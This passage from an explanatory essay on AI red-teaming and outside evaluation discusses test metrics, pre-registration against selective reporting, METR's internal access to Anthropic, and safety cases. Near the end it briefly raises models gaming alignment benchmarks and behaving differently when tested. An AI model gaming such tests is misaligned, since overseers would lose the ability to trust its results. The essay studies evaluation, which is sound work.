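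The company should also compare its test results with samples of real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. But it can do this only after people have begun using the model, and the samples will probably miss rare attackers, who may account for a handful of conversations in a million.

### The result depends on the testers

Organisers of a red-teaming exercise have to predict how a model might cause harm, and CSET points out that these predictions determine whom they recruit and what they ask the team to try. A team of security engineers may find many ways to extract data but never notice that a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in a regional dialect. The workshop's participants agreed that AI red-teaming has no established best practices.

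CSET wants testers to be able to say that one system was "red-teamed well in comparison to" another. It suggests, among other things, using edit distance, which counts how many characters or words must change to turn one text into another. "Cat" and "cart" differ by one letter. Testers could measure how far they had to alter a blocked request before the model complied, then compare the distances for the old and new versions of the model.

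Edit distance would put a number on something that testers now describe in words, but it measures how much the wording changes, not how hard the attack is to find. Translating a request into French changes almost every word and takes seconds, while a tester might need days to find a one-word change that makes the model fail. Edit distance would therefore be more useful for comparing two versions of a model under the same kind of attack than for comparing different kinds of attack.

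CSET also proposes listing what a model may do instead of everything it may not. This suits narrow products. If a chatbot may only discuss opening hours and deliveries, two testers will usually agree that it has failed when it gives investment advice. The approach suits a general assistant less well, because nobody could list everything it may do.

Standard methods would make results easier to compare, and CSET recommends that a body such as NIST collect and publish them. Red-teaming would still need varied testers. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading models as "jagged", meaning that a model may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. If safe behaviour is also jagged, a model that withstands experts may still behave unsafely with an ordinary user, and a standard exercise with only experts would miss this every time.

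The *International AI Safety Report* shows how scope shapes evidence. The 2025 edition addressed bias and privacy. The 2026 edition covers manipulation but leaves out the other two, because its organisers narrowed it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A reader who relies on the newer edition will find no assessment of bias or privacy, though neither had become less important.

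### The developer sets the terms

Developers usually choose which tests to run, how long to spend on them and which results to publish, so they can mislead customers without reporting any false numbers.

Suppose a developer trains ten candidate versions of a model, each with a harm rate of 0.5%, and tests each with 520 requests. Any one version has only a 7.4% chance of producing no harmful responses. But if the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten produces none is about 54%. If the developer releases that version and reports only its result, customers will see what looks like good evidence of a lower harm rate, even though the version passed by chance.

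Pre-registration prevents selective reporting. Before seeing any results, the developer gives an outside body a dated plan that names the model versions, inputs, grader and pass mark, and commits to reporting every run. If the plan lists ten runs and the developer reports only one clean run, anyone who compares the report with the plan will notice that nine are missing. The plan can also set a minimum testing time, so that a developer that cuts testing from a month to a week to meet a release date has to explain why.

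A red team can't list its prompts in advance, because it chooses each one based on the model's earlier answers. It can still register the harm it will look for, the number of testers and hours, and the rules for grading. The outside body has to reject vague plans, such as "we will test for bias", because they leave the important choices open.

Independent researchers can also test products without the developer's invitation, but doing so may break the terms of use. For example, a researcher who opens 200 accounts to see whether a loan chatbot treats dialects differently could lose the accounts or face a lawsuit. Developers or lawmakers could protect good-faith research if researchers avoid real people's data and report serious faults privately before publishing them. These conditions would need careful wording, since an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Even with this protection, researchers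 would see only the finished product, not unpublished material such as the results of the developer's own tests.

### METR's access to Anthropic

An outside evaluator can see much more if the developer gives it internal access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wrote that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

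Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes. METR publishes its own findings, which Anthropic can't veto, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in categories set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the company's terms and gives customer data, privileged legal material and details of model architecture as examples of these categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

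Redactions can still remove much of the evidence. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

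For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it described in October. METR had started the work in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know the gaps exist, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what the missing evidence showed.

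Access also let METR compare Anthropic's private and public statements. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's private report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible but sounded more certain than the private one, and no outsider could have discovered this by testing the model.

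METR has avoided some obvious conflicts of interest. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to, and free use of, their models. METR also takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). It promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove.

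Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism. The objection about authority still applies because METR is there by Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls into one of the redaction categories. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including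 their funding and independence. If governments gave evaluators a legal right of access, that would largely meet the objection about authority.

The arrangement is still better than earlier ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that in its pilot with several companies earlier in 2026, the companies could not block the report, but any of them could withdraw without METR disclosing it. If the companies with the worst results had withdrawn, readers would have seen only the better results and not known that any company was missing. Some agreements before the pilot had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

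METR's published work at Anthropic concerns catastrophic risk and the pace of research, so an employer can't cite it as evidence that Claude treats job applicants fairly. But an evaluator with the same kind of access inside a company could check whether the company's system card left out paired tests for bias that went badly.

### Other outside testers

Access usually has to come from the developer, which makes it hard to combine with full independence. METR has tested some Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, without any involvement from their developers. It needed nobody's permission to publish, but it could examine only what the developers had released. Other kinds of outside tester face similar choices:

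| Tester | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit working inside the company | Sees internal evidence and can publish its conclusions | The company controls redactions and can end the access |
| Paid contractor | Can test the exact product a customer will use | Depends on the client for income, and the contract may let the client withhold results |
| Government institute or regulator | May have a legal right to documents and access | Confidentiality rules may keep the results from customers |
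| Public exercise | Brings in many languages and kinds of user | Testers have little time and usually see only the model's replies |
| Company's network of outside experts | Adds specialist and local knowledge | The company runs the programme that examines its own products |

*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a network of the last kind, Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify new risks and improve security testing. Regional experts can find faults that a central team would miss, as testers from nine Asian countries did in Singapore's search for stereotypes. A customer should still ask whether the alliance's members may publish findings that Microsoft dislikes.

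"Independently tested" can describe any row of the table. A paid contractor with full access and a right to publish may provide better evidence than a nonprofit with neither, so customers should ask about the terms of the testing as well as who did it.

### Accountability, and the developers' reply

Even an independent red team answers only part of what the public may want to know. Drawing on fieldwork and interviews, Friedler, Singh and colleagues find in *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief from the research institute Data Society, that red-teaming advances accountability when it is used to identify risks so that someone can fix them. It is much less able to reduce real-world harm or assess a system's overall safety. They want companies to combine it with algorithmic impact assessments, external audits and public consultation.

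Each of these could add to what a red team finds in a hiring tool. A red team might discover that the tool marks down applicants with a two-year gap in their careers. An impact assessment, done before a system goes into use to identify who it could harm, would estimate how many parents and carers have such gaps. An audit would check whether they actually receive fewer interviews. In a consultation, applicants might say that they don't want software to judge career gaps at all, which adversarial prompts would not have revealed.

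Developers reply that openness has drawbacks. CSET accepts that companies have understandable reasons to keep test details private, including proprietary data and the security risk of revealing how they look for weaknesses. Outside evaluation also takes skilled people a long time. METR's assessment took about 28 weeks of full-time work to answer one broad question about one company, and a small developer might struggle to support several such assessments a year.

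Security is a good reason to withhold successful attacks, especially before the developer has fixed the fault. It is a weak reason to withhold totals, because knowing that a chatbot failed 12 of 2,000 privacy tests doesn't help anyone break into it. It hardly applies to bias tests, because a set of paired CVs contains no attack, although publishing the whole set could let later models train on it. Commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold details of training, but a developer that withholds its failure rate is mainly protecting its reputation.

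The cost argument is stronger, and it supports matching the effort to the risk. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries doesn't need an on-site evaluator, but an outside test of every major version can be worth its cost for a tool that screens a million job applicants a year.

### Combining tests in a safety argument

No single test covers all these causes of failure, so a developer has to combine several kinds of evidence. A structured safety argument, often called a safety case, starts with one precise claim and lists everything that must be true for it to hold. The claim for a hiring tool might be that changing a man's name to a woman's lowers the recommendation rate by no more than 3 percentage points for the employers who use it. The argument could have four parts:

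| What must be true | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The test would reveal a larger gap | It detects a gap of that size in a tool with a planted bias |
| The test CVs resemble real ones | A comparison with a sample of recent applications |
| Employers use the version that the developer tested | Version records, and a new test after each change |
| Someone would notice if the gap grew | Regular paired tests on the live product |

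The claim fails if any of its four parts fails. If each part is 90% likely to hold and the parts are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 66%. Writing the argument out helps the developer see which parts need more work. For example, testing another thousand CV pairs would do little good if nobody has checked that the CVs resemble real ones.

A written argument also gives outsiders something specific to criticise. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about catastrophic risk from AI that automates research in Anthropic's February risk report, and expected the company to update the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. With only a list of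 test scores, METR could not have accepted one part of the argument and questioned another.

Such arguments are still uncommon. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies because they don't make structured, standardised claims that others can cleanly verify. Cotra is writing about loss of control over AI, for which researchers have no settled measurements. Bias in hiring is an easier case, since a paired test can directly check a claim about the effect of names.

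Cotra also points out that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. If it has, a model could pass all of them by gaming them.

The effect of a shared flaw is easy to underestimate. Suppose a company runs three tests for prejudice against a dialect, and each test catches a prejudiced model 80% of the time and always passes a fair one. If the tests are independent, a prejudiced model has a 0.8% chance of passing all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so a fair model is 125 times as likely to do so.

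Now suppose all three tests use the same grader, and there is a 10% chance that it can't recognise this prejudice at all, in which case a prejudiced model passes every test. The prejudiced model's chance of passing all three rises to about 10.7% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008), and the odds in favour of the fair model drop to about 9 to 1. More tests with that grader could never raise the odds above 10 to 1. One more equally sensitive test, graded by people who speak the dialect and don't share the flaw, would raise them to about 47 to 1.
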